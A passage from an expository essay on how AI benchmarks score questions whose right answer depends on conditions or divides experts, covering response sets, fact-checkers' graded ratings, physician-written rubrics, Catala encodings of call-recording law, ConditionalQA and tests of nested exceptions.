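However, a student who knows no medicine can earn half a point on the strep question by always answering "unchanged". If panels rarely choose the ends of the scale, anyone who avoids the ends will earn credit, and part of the gap between models and physicians may come from how readily each uses them.

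### Response sets

Soft labels and partial credit usually start from forced choice, in which each expert picks one answer. A lawyer may think that a speakerphone call in a half-empty café could reasonably count as confidential or not, but must still pick one, and the answer key doesn't record the lawyer's doubt. The alternative is to ask experts to select every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set.

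Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, give the example of a rater who must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, and a Dutch person as a slur from the Second World War. Both "yes" and "no" are correct on some reasonable reading, so both belong in what they call the valid response set. A model's true performance is then the probability that its answer falls anywhere inside the set:

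M* = P(Ŷ ∈ V)

In a simulation, scoring against an answer key with one label per item underestimated the model's true performance, and the underestimate grew as more items had several valid answers.

Guerdan and colleagues argue against dropping such items, because some subjects, such as harmful speech, would then have few questions left. Collecting a response set for every item is expensive, so they also show how to bound the true score with less information. Suppose a model matches the answer key on 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions, and the key lists one valid answer for each. If 20 of the questions have more than one valid answer but nobody knows which 20, the model's true score is between 70 and 90, because as many as 20 of its other 30 answers might be valid. If the builder knows which 20 they are, and the model's answer differs from the key on eight of them, the true score is between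 70 and 78.

Knowing which items divide the experts is therefore useful in itself. AcuityBench (2026), a medical benchmark, gives separate scores for cases where experts agreed and cases that are ambiguous. Separate scores keep a model's mistakes on clear cases visible, and taking one side of an open question doesn't lower its score on the clear ones.

### What forced choice hides

Two groups of lawyers can give the same forced-choice answers while holding very different views. Suppose that in the first group, 65 percent think only "confidential" is a defensible answer for the café call, and 35 percent think only "not confidential" is. In the second, 20 percent accept only "confidential", 20 percent accept only "not confidential" and 60 percent accept both. When they must choose, three-quarters of those who accept both say "confidential". Both groups therefore split 65–35, but the first is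 sharply divided, while each answer is acceptable to 80 percent of the second.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, express the general relationship as

O = F(Eθ*)

The term θ* is the share of experts who would hold each response set if they worked carefully. E gives the probability that an expert reports a different set by mistake. F gives the probability that an expert who accepts several answers will pick each one when forced to choose. O is the share of experts who end up choosing each answer. In the second population of lawyers, θ* is 20, 20 and 60 percent, and under F, three-quarters of the 60 percent pick "confidential".

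The builder wants θ* but sees only O. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if experts make no mistakes, the builder can determine θ* from O only when the question has a separate option for each possible response set. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a third option, such as "both are reasonable". For the sentence about recording phone calls, a lawyer would probably want that option to read "it depends on the state".

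This matters when builders choose a judge, a language model that grades other models' responses. They usually test several candidates on responses that people have already rated and pick the one that agrees with those ratings most often. Suppose doctors rate 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. For 60 replies, only one rating is defensible. For the other 40, both ratings are defensible, but the doctors pick "safe" when they have to choose. Judge X rates all 60 clear replies correctly but picks "unsafe" for the 40 debatable ones, so it agrees with the doctors on 60. Judge Y gets 20 of the clear replies wrong but picks "safe" for the debatable ones, so it agrees on 80. The builder chooses Y, even though all of X's ratings were defensible.

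In the final version of this work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found the effect with real models too. They tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, and the judges they chose by the usual forced-choice method performed as much as 31 percent worse than those they chose using response sets. The typical gap was smaller, but a badly chosen judge distorts the score of every model it grades.

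If a response set contains both "true" and "false", every response to a true-or-false question passes, and the item tests nothing. A model could tell every caller in San Francisco that recording is fine and lose no marks. The remedy is to also ask the model for its own response set and compare it with the reference set. A model that answers only "true" then loses marks for leaving out "false".

### Where each answer holds

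A harder problem for soft labels is that they don't record when each answer is right. Suppose six lawyers from New York and four from California judge the sentence "You may record a phone call you take part in", each by the law of their own state. The soft label is 0.6 "true" and 0.4 "false". A model that predicts these shares gets a perfect score, but a caller who learns that 60 percent of lawyers would say yes still doesn't know whether recording is legal where they live. A different mix of lawyers would change the shares even though the law stayed the same. The café call might also produce a 60–40 split, but there the lawyers would disagree because "confidential" is vague.

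A model can even match the shares without ever indicating that the experts are divided. Evaluators often estimate a model's distribution of answers by asking it the same question many times. If the model answers "true" without qualification six times out of ten and "false" the other four, it perfectly matches a panel that split 60 to 40. But each user gets a confident answer that may be wrong for them.

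Plank's advice to publish details about annotators is a partial reply. If the file lists where each lawyer practises, anyone can sort the labels by state and see that the 60–40 split comes from New York lawyers all answering "true" and California lawyers all answering "false". Written reasons also help. Two of the LeWiDi datasets include the annotators' explanations, and Leonardelli and colleagues report that these consistently improved predictions. Only a written reason would reveal California's exception for gathering evidence of extortion. Sorting by state wouldn't be enough, because every Californian lawyer might know both the rule and the exception.

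The reply works, but accepting it means dropping part of the original view. Once a builder has sorted the labels and read the reasons, storing the condition is useful, and the shares add little. The shares remain useful for the café call, where no additional fact would make the lawyers agree.

### Small panels and popular errors

Even then, a small panel estimates the shares badly. If 60 percent of all lawyers would call the café conversation confidential, a random panel of ten will favor the opposite answer about one time in six and tie about one time in five. LeWiDi's irony items had even fewer labels, about five each. Partial credit magnifies this sampling error. On the strep question, "unchanged" earns 0.5 points, but it would earn 2/7 = 0.29 if one of the three doctors who chose it had said "less likely" instead, and 4/5 = 0.8 if one doctor had switched in the other direction.

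Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of items, so a model's total score is steadier than its score on any one question. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, using a single rating per item led to the wrong decision about whether to block a response on 30 percent of items. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. But when the question offered an option for every response set, one rating per item worked as well as three did without a complete list of options.

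Larger panels don't correct an error that most experts make. Suppose the question is whether the sentence about phone calls is true throughout the United States, and nine lawyers in ten say "true" because they have forgotten California. The soft label rewards a model for predicting 0.9 "true". Partial credit gives 1 point to the wrong answer and 0.11 to the right one. A response set that admits only answers supported by at least half the panel would include the wrong answer and exclude the right one.

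In principle, errors don't count as human label variation, but Plank concedes that telling the two apart is an unsolved problem. One of the LeWiDi datasets was built in an attempt to solve it. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, then made 7,732 judgments about whether the labels and explanations were valid. This should catch slips that people recognise on a second look. But the competition used only the first-round labels, so it also rewarded systems for predicting the slips.

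Defenders of soft labels can fairly answer that a majority vote would produce a worse label from the same panel. It would store "true" and discard the answer of the only lawyer who remembered California, whereas a soft label of 0.9 and 0.1 at least gives someone a reason to look up the statute. But if all ten lawyers had forgotten California, the soft label would be 1 and 0, and the same ten people would probably approve it in a second review.

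## Degrees of truth and lists of criteria

A soft label can be 0.6 because experts disagree. Other answer keys use partial scores because the claim, or the response to it, is only partly right. Fact-checkers grade the claim on a scale from true to false, while builders of medical benchmarks more often grade the response against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

### PolitiFact's six ratings

PolitiFact, an American website that checks statements by politicians and other public figures, has the best-known scale. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defines its ratings roughly as follows:

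| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarifying or adding to |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly false | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

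A reporter recommends a rating and at least three editors decide. If a statement makes several assertions, the editors look at each one but publish a single rating for the whole.

Wang (2017) turned these ratings into LIAR, a dataset of about 12,800 short statements for which a system must predict PolitiFact's rating. Wang also included ratings from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, which records whether politicians have changed their position, and relabelled "half flip" as "half true", although a politician who has partly changed position may have been right or wrong both times.

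LIAR's ratings are ordered, but Wang counted only exact matches, so predicting "mostly true" for a true statement counts as the same error as predicting "pants on fire". The best system matched 27 percent of the ratings, compared with 21 percent for always predicting the most common one.

More recent models also struggled. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models, now dated, on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Without web search or extra reasoning, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each rating equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The best reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but those summaries included the ratings. A model can have the facts right and still score low on this task if it draws the line between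 "half true" and "mostly false" in a different place from PolitiFact's editors.

### One grade for three defects

PolitiFact has itself changed what "half true" means. An earlier definition from PolitiFact described a statement that is accurate but leaves out important details, while the later one describes a statement that is only partly accurate. Consider three things that a caller in California might hear about recording phone calls:

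| Statement | Defect | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "You may record a phone call you take part in." | Leaves out a condition | Only where one party's consent is enough |
| "Federal law lets you record your own calls, and it overrides stricter state laws." | The second part is false | States may pass stricter laws |
| "Federal law lets you record your own calls." | Implies that recording is legal in California | California law also applies, and it normally requires everyone's consent |

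An editor could reasonably rate all three "half true". A model that gives the same rating gets full marks even if it can't identify which correction the caller needs, or if it based the rating on the mistaken idea that the law allows people to record only the first half of a call.

A middle grade makes more sense for vague claims than for claims with exceptions. "That call in the café was confidential" may be almost literally half true, because the call is a borderline case, in what Hart called the penumbra. The general claim about recording isn't half true in any state.

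Researchers who combine ratings from several fact-checkers have to decide which defect "half true" refers to. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, converted it to "Partly False/Misleading", which keeps the ambiguity. The dataset *FACTors* (2025) has separate labels for "partially true" and "misleading". *VeriTaS* (2026) scores a claim's veracity separately from how well it covers the context. The third statement in the table would then score high on veracity and low on context coverage, and the second would lose points on veracity. The first is harder to place, because whether it is false or merely incomplete depends on whether the listener assumes "in some states".

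AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) replaces the scale with labels that describe the evidence. It contains 4,568 real-world claims. Professional fact-checkers had already examined these claims (*Ev2R*, 2024), and systems must find evidence on the web before judging them. The labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers claims with evidence on both sides and technically true claims that mislead by leaving out context. Annotators agreed fairly well on the verdicts (kappa = 0.619).

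This separates missing evidence from mixed evidence, which "half true" doesn't do. But the phone claim still fits badly. It would be labeled "conflicting evidence" because New York's statute supports it and California's refutes it. The statutes don't actually conflict, since each governs its own state. AVeriTeC also stores the questions annotators asked about each claim and the answers they found. A reader would learn far more from an entry such as "Does California require everyone's consent?" than from the verdict.

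### Agreement on the middle grades

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which awards one to four Pinocchios. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives an overall kappa of 0.52. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter (2017) that Lim had matched the two scales too rigidly, since two Pinocchios could mean either "half true" or "mostly false". That defence is fair, but it also means that nobody can reliably translate one newsroom's middle grades into another's.

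*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) later found the same pattern in statements that Donald Trump made as president. The *Post*'s and PolitiFact's ratings had a correlation of only 0.45. The two outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the *Post*'s Pinocchio ratings for "half true" statements looked random. When Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection, the *Post* gave the claim four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land. The correlation probably understates agreement, because the *Post*'s data included only statements with two or more Pinocchios, and most disagreements were by a single grade.

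Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used a larger sample. They found 749 claims from the website Snopes that matched claims on PolitiFact, and the ratings were identical for 521 of them (69.6 percent). They then examined the other 228 by hand:

- In 98 cases the rating systems differed. Snopes has extra labels such as "miscaptioned" and "scam".
- In 59 cases the fact-checkers focused on different parts of the story.
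- In 57 cases the claims were similar but differed in a key detail.
- Nearly all the rest came down to timing, and only one was a real contradiction.

Lee and colleagues call this high agreement, and the sites do agree about the facts. Both knew, for example, that members of Congress had not received a 21 percent pay rise. Snopes rated the claim that they had "false", but PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. A benchmark that uses either site's ratings as its answer key would mark the other site's rating wrong.

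Using fewer grades doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts with fact-checking experience rated about 300 test claims as true or false, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39. Their written reasons showed that they mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and the experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence showed "most". Using more grades doesn't help either, at least among untrained people. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports alphas between 0.066 and 0.131 for crowd workers, whether they used three, six or 100 levels.

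Coders can disagree about the middle category even when they don't have to judge the truth themselves. For *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), two coders read 100 replies by the chatbot Grok and recorded whether each one called a post true, false or mixed, or declined to answer. When both coders chose "true" or "false", they agreed 99 percent of the time. Across all four categories they agreed 84 percent, and nearly all the disagreements were about "mixed".

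In Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), PolitiFact's founder concedes that a rating such as "half true" is subjective, but defends it as a service to people who don't want to read a 1,000-word article. That is a good reason to give readers a rating, but a benchmark doesn't need to save readers time, so its builder can also store the reasons for each rating.

### Doctors checking claims from Reddit

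The most direct evidence about graded verdicts in medicine comes from *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took health claims from Reddit posts and used a search tool to find ten abstracts of randomised trials for each claim. Five clinical experts read the post and the abstracts, then chose one of six labels: supports, partially supports, inconclusive, partially refutes, refutes, or no relevant abstracts. They could also give a second verdict based on their own expertise. Each expert checked 20 claims over three rounds, with meetings in each round to discuss disagreements and improve the guidelines.

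In the last round the experts checked the same five claims. Kappa was 0.124 for the verdicts based on the trials and −0.184, worse than chance, for those based on expertise. In 20 of the 25 judgments, the expert found no relevant trial. For three of the claims, none of the five experts found one.

The first kappa understates how much the experts agreed, because one label dominated, as it did when the French lawyers answered "no" to almost every pair. Five claims are also too few for a precise estimate. "Unverifiable" here meant only that none of the ten trials addressed the claim. One patient asked whether grapefruit changes the effect of two epilepsy drugs. Researchers may never run a trial of this, but a pharmacologist might answer from other evidence.

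Joseph and colleagues' stronger argument against verdicts comes from the experts' discussions. Some claims were too unclear to grade. One patient wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which could mean easing menstrual symptoms or skipping periods altogether. Other claims remained contested after clarification. Suppose someone says pineapple juice clears up sinus problems within days. Two doctors who know the same facts might disagree about how bad the error is. One might call it a small inaccuracy, since the juice may help a little in time, while the other might call it a serious falsehood, because a patient could rely on the juice instead of treatment.

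The experts often wrote similar explanations but chose different labels, and they often accepted each other's explanations as valid. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a fact-checking system should ask patients what they mean and explain the evidence without reducing it to one verdict. This finding also suggests that an answer key should store the points a good explanation has to make.

### How a rubric works

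OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this for 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic. A model writes the next reply, and a second model checks it against criteria written by physicians. The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries and wrote 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive ones describe something a good reply should do, and negative ones describe a mistake. The score for one conversation is

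score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Meeting a negative criterion subtracts points, so a reply can score below zero. The model's final score is its average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A rubric can include a positive criterion that requires the reply to state a condition, for example that penicillin suits strep throat unless the patient is allergic. Another can reward asking for a missing fact, such as whether the patient has any allergies. A negative criterion can penalise recommending penicillin for every patient.

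Here is a small legal rubric for answers to a user who asks "May I record a phone call I take part in?" without saying where they live. Response A is "Yes. Federal law lets you record any call you're on, and you don't have to tell anyone." Response B is "It depends on where you and the other person are. Federal law and most states need only your consent, but California and some others need everyone's."

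| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that federal law generally lets a party record the call | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says that some states require everyone's consent | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Says that the answer depends on where both callers are | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mentions an exception to the consent rule, such as gathering evidence of extortion | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Presents recording as legal without conditions | −8 | −8 | 0 |
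| Total | 20 available | −3 | 17 |

A scores −3/20 = −0.15 and B scores 17/20 = 0.85. If the answer key were just "true", A would have been marked correct, and a grader might have rejected B for not answering. The rubric also shows why B didn't get full marks, which a grade of "mostly true" would not.

Some rubrics also record whether a failure is an error or an omission. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in most of their 17,688 criteria. In their terms, telling a user that California requires only one party's consent would be an error, and not mentioning California would be an omission. The 30 models they tested more often made outright errors when determining a cancer's stage, and more often left out necessary decisions when planning follow-up care. A builder who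 wants to catch oversimplification needs this distinction, because an oversimplified answer can consist entirely of correct statements.

### Physicians' agreement on criteria

Breaking an answer into criteria doesn't remove disagreement, since HealthBench's physicians still disagreed about whether some replies met them. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a large test of such disagreement. Its benchmark has 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. Two groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, separately judged the same responses from 11 models to 250 cases, and each group made 82,500 decisions.

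The groups' agreement, again measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. Each group marked about half the criteria as met, so random marking would have produced about 0.5. This puts the physicians a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They seem to have agreed more than the fact-checkers, who scored 0.39 on whole claims, but the tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

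The cases with low agreement often involved plausible responses that left something implicit, such as a restriction on a medication or the point at which a patient needs emergency care. In the phone example, "check your local rules before recording" might or might not count as saying that some states require everyone's consent. Graders will probably disagree most about conditions that a response only hints at, so a criterion should specify how explicitly the response must state the condition.

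### Blind spots, padding and automated graders

A rubric contains only what its writers thought of. If whoever wrote the one above had forgotten California, they might have kept only the first criterion, and Response A would have scored 100 percent. In ClinConsensus, a second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that remained after screening. This catches one person's oversight, but not one that the whole profession shares. A Californian lawyer who read the incomplete rubric could still see that it didn't mention state law and add a criterion, but couldn't find that omission from the label "half true".

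Critics also worry that rubrics reward padding. A model that lists every possible caveat will meet more criteria than one that gives only the two that matter. Some ClinConsensus results fit this worry. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these met only 34 percent of the criteria. The 11 models met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent across the full benchmark, even with a stricter automated grader. The models may have given better answers, but busy doctors also write briefly, and short answers tend to meet fewer of the about 30 criteria for each case.

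Zheng and colleagues respond with a threshold. A response that meets nine or fewer criteria scores zero, and one that meets ten or more scores (s − 9)/21, where s is the number of criteria met. Meeting 10 criteria therefore scores about 5 percent, and meeting 20 scores 52 percent. The threshold is meant to stop models from scoring points for generic good behaviour, such as adding a disclaimer, while missing the substance of the case. Models met 60.2 percent of the generic criteria but only 38.8 percent of those about the case's clinical content. In about half the cases, a response could pass the threshold on generic criteria alone, though only about 1 percent of the passing responses in those cases did so.

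The threshold doesn't penalize irrelevant caveats. Negative points can, for example by subtracting 3 points for a warning about California when both callers are in New York. ClinConsensus has no negative points, and Zheng and colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Zhang and colleagues found a related danger in prompting. Models given a detailed checklist of what to cover made better decisions, but they also made more unsupported statements and followed safety requirements less well.

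Large rubrics also depend on automated graders, because few builders can pay physicians for tens of thousands of decisions on every new model. These graders are consistent, and in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), repeated verdicts on the same response and criterion matched about 95 percent of the time. But a grader can be consistently too strict. GPT-5.1, the main grader for ClinConsensus, marked 36.9 percent of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0 and 54.3 percent. A much smaller model trained on physicians' decisions agreed more closely with both groups, with an average macro-F1 of 0.826 against GPT-5.1's 0.759. Four models appeared in both graders' top five, so the choice of grader affected the scores more than the ranking.

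A loosely written criterion can reward a wrong response even if the grader applies it perfectly. Suppose a response says that New York requires everyone's consent and California requires only one party's. It has the law backwards, but it earns 8 points for meeting the criterion "says that some states require everyone's consent." The builder can prevent this by matching each rule to its state in the criterion, as in "says that California requires everyone's consent and New York does not."

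## Writing the conditions into the answer

The criterion "says that California requires everyone's consent and New York does not" already contains part of the law. Researchers in legal informatics, the study of how computers can represent and process law, would put the whole rule in the answer key. They argue that a rule with exceptions has an exact structure, made up of a default rule and others that override it, each with a condition. A key that stores this structure gives the right answer for any caller and shows which condition a response left out.

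### Default logic

Classical logic handles exceptions poorly. Suppose we accept as premises that a person on a call may record it, and that a person on a confidential call in California may not record it without everyone's consent. These premises contradict each other for someone on a confidential call in Los Angeles who doesn't have that consent, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Classical logic is also monotonic, which means that a new fact never removes a conclusion, but new facts can remove conclusions drawn from defeasible rules, such as the one about penicillin.

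The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for this kind of reasoning in 1980. A rule in default logic has the form

a : b / c

We can conclude *c* if *a* is true and *b* is consistent with everything known. In the phone example, *a* is "the caller takes part in the call", *b* is "no exception applies" and *c* is "the caller may record". Once we learn that an exception applies, *b* is no longer consistent with the known facts, so *c* no longer follows.

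Two defaults can still support opposite conclusions. Prioritised default logic therefore ranks them, and the higher-ranked default takes precedence when both apply. The ranking can be partial, so defaults that never apply together don't need to be ranked against each other.

In *A Logic for Statutes*, Lawsky (2018) argues that at least some reasoning from statutes works like this even after courts have settled what every word means. Legal scholars had mostly treated that stage as simple deduction. Lawsky's main example is the US tax code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) agree, and in *Catala* they use Section 121 of the code to show why. Its first paragraph exempts the profit when people sell their main home. The next paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, and the one after that raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A later paragraph cancels the exemption for anyone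 who used it for another sale in the previous two years. The first paragraph doesn't mention any of these limits, so someone who stops reading there can get the wrong answer.

A programmer could merge a statute's general rule and its exceptions into one long condition that classical logic can handle. But programmers usually list the exceptions first, while statutes start with the general rule. Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, to keep the statute's order so that a lawyer can compare each paragraph with its code.

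### The phone rule in Catala

In Catala, the coder labels the general rule and marks each exception with the label of the rule it overrides. Assume that the caller takes part in the call, and leave out California's stricter rule for mobile phones. The law on recording then looks roughly like this:

```
label general
definition may_record equals true

label california
exception general
definition may_record under condition
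  california_law and confidential and not all_consent
consequence equals false

label evidence
exception california
definition may_record under condition
  gathering_evidence_of_listed_crime
consequence equals true

label bad_purpose
exception evidence
definition may_record under condition
  purpose_is_crime_or_tort
consequence equals false
```

The program checks exceptions before the rules they override, so the deepest rule whose condition holds decides the answer. Here is the result for three callers, none of whom tells the other person about the recording:

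| Facts | Rules that apply | Rule that decides | May they record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A New Yorker records a landlord, also in New York | general | general | Yes |
| A caller in Los Angeles records a private call to a doctor there | general, california | california | No |
| A caller in Los Angeles records a local blackmailer to collect evidence | general, california, evidence | evidence | Yes |

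If the third caller also plans to use the tape to blackmail the blackmailer, the fourth rule applies and the answer becomes "no" again.

The law determines how the rules rank, so the coder has to look up the ranking. California's ban overrides the federal permission only because Congress let states be stricter. The fourth rule outranks the third because California's exception lifts only California's ban, and the federal ban on recording for a criminal purpose still applies.

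An encoded rule can also generate test questions. Leaving aside criminal purpose, the recording rule depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether California law governs, whether the call is confidential, whether everyone consents, and whether the caller is gathering evidence of a listed crime. These make 16 combinations, and recording is illegal in only one. On a test with one question per combination, a model that always answers that recording is legal would therefore score 94 percent. To test the exceptions, a builder has to include many more questions about them than random selection would produce.

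### From a rule to a label

In default logic, if a user never mentions where they live, "no exception applies" is consistent with everything known, so it follows that the user may record. An answer key shouldn't copy this inference, because it is the oversimplification the key is supposed to catch. The builder therefore has to separate what is false from what nobody has stated. When a fact is missing, the key should give the answer for each value it could take, unless all the answers are the same.

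Most graders can't read Catala, so the benchmark item also needs a version in words. A workable label has five fields:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | No |
| Conditions | The caller takes part in the call, and New York law governs it | California law governs the call, the call is confidential, and someone on it hasn't consented |
| Exceptions | The caller records in order to commit a crime or tort | The caller is gathering evidence of extortion or another crime listed in § 633.5 |
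| Authority | Federal wiretap statute; New York Penal Law | California Penal Code, §§ 632 and 633.5 |
| Date | January 2026 | January 2026 |

An exception may need its own exceptions field, as California's does when the caller has a criminal purpose. The authority field lets a second lawyer check the entry without repeating the research, and the date shows when someone last checked it.

### ConditionalQA

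The best-known benchmark with keys of this kind is ConditionalQA, which Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) describe in *Conditional QA*. Its questions are about 652 documents from the UK government's website, on subjects such as visas, benefits and driving penalties. Crowd workers in the UK saw only a document's table of contents and opening section, then invented a situation and a question. Because they hadn't read the rest, they often left out facts the answer depends on, as real users do. Other workers, trained one-on-one, read the whole document and recorded every answer together with any condition the situation left open.

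In one example, Ann's husband has died of cancer and she asks whether she can get help with the funeral costs. The key holds two answers. "Yes" applies if she is arranging the funeral in the UK, and "no" may apply if another close relative of her husband is in work. The key doesn't list the requirement about her relationship to him because she has already stated it.

The benchmark has 3,427 questions, of which 803 have at least one conditional answer. Workers created 325 of the questions by taking an existing question and moving one of its conditions into the user's situation. A model should then leave that condition out of its answer.

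The metric multiplies the score for each answer by a score for its conditions:

score = (γ / n) × Σ (answer match × F1 of its conditions)

Here n is the number of answers in the key. The answer match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the one in the key and 0 otherwise. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's conditions that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's conditions that the model found). The factor γ is 1 if the model gives at most n answers. If it gives more, say m, γ falls to e^(1−m/n), which penalizes listing every possible answer.

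A 26-year-old first-time buyer asks whether they are eligible for a government home loan. In the answer key, the answer is "yes" if the buyer can afford the fees and interest and an eligible builder is selling the home, but "no" if the buyer has ever had a sharia-compliant mortgage.

| Response | Answers alone | Answers with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", without conditions | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Yes", with one of its two conditions | 0.5 | 0.33 |
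| "Yes" and "no", without conditions | 1 | 0 |
| "Yes" and "no", with all three conditions | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. Dividing by the two answers in the key gives 0.33.

The first systems did badly. On yes-or-no questions, the best of three matched the answers 64.9 percent of the time, when always saying "yes" would have scored 62.2. The best scores for answers and conditions together came from systems that never predicted a condition, because about three-quarters of the answerable questions have none, and adding a single unnecessary condition to one of those answers reduces its score to zero. A system that can't tell which answers need conditions therefore does best by leaving them all out. Since an overall average can reward the oversimplification the benchmark was built to detect, the conditional questions need a separate score.

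*Chain of Condition* (Lin, Lai and Feng, 2024) got better results by splitting the task into three steps. A language model first lists the conditions in the document and notes whether they are joined by "and" or "or". It then checks each condition against the user's situation. Finally, a short Python program works out which missing conditions still matter. For example, if a rule accepts either the child's biological father or a partner who has lived with the user for three years, and the user's partner is the father, how long they have lived together doesn't matter.

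| Exact-match score (%) | All questions: answers | All questions: with conditions | Conditional questions: answers | Conditional questions: with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall system, 2021 | 44.4 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5, Chain of Condition | 64.6 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4, Chain of Condition | 70.8 | 56.9 | – | – |
| People | 82.6 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 48.3 |

Lin and colleagues gave the models in this table only the relevant sections of each document, which makes the task easier than it was in 2021. When they replaced the Python program with GPT-3.5's own reasoning, its answers stayed the same, but the score with conditions fell from 52.9 to 36.7. The model could often judge the individual conditions and still combine them wrongly.

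The bottom row shows that people with the whole document in front of them matched the stored answers and conditions on fewer than half of the conditional questions. They answered only 80 questions in all and had less training than the workers who wrote the answer key, so some of the mismatch is their own error. But some of it probably reflects reasonable disagreement about which passages count as conditions, and a model would lose points for the same reason.

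More recent tests still use old models. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) combines document search with a network of facts extracted from the documents, and tests no model newer than GPT-4o. The method raised average F1 for answers to 67.6, but on conditional questions it scored 48.9, below the 52.0 of an earlier method. These results aren't comparable with the joint scores in the table, and neither set shows how the models of late 2026 would do.

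*CondAmbigQA* (2025) scores conditions, answers and citations separately, which shows where a model went wrong. But its demand for conditions can go too far. It lists as a model failure an answer to "Who wrote Hamlet?" that gave no condition about rival theories of authorship, though most people who ask that question would be better served by "Shakespeare".

### Exceptions to exceptions

ConditionalQA stores a flat list of conditions for each answer. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests how models handle exceptions that have their own exceptions. The study compares language models with a rule engine developed by Aethis, a company all three authors work with, so they had an interest in the models failing.

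The evaluation uses 225 purpose-written cases in four areas. Two of the areas are real requirements for British citizenship, one is an invented statute on spacecraft crews, and one is an invented insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market. Each model received the full text of the rules and a list of facts, and had to decide whether the person or claim qualified. It tried each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

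The spacecraft statute has a rule on flight readiness:

- Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

As a formula, a person passes if

(hours ≥ 500 and licence) or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or (hours ≥ 1,000)

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails the first two parts and passes the third, which is enough. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person on all three tries, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. The scores on the 68 spacecraft cases were:

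| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | not retested |

Simpson and colleagues describe two patterns of failure. In "exemption anchoring", a model identifies that the applicant fails the main requirement but gives too little weight to the exemptions, though any one would be enough. In "exception chain collapse", it fails to track which exception cancels which. Every frontier model they tested got all the citizenship cases right. The rules in those cases offer alternative routes but don't nest as deeply.

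In March, the models' only errors were rejections of people and claims that qualified. Opus 4.6 failed all 70 further attempts at the seven cases it had gotten wrong, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent.

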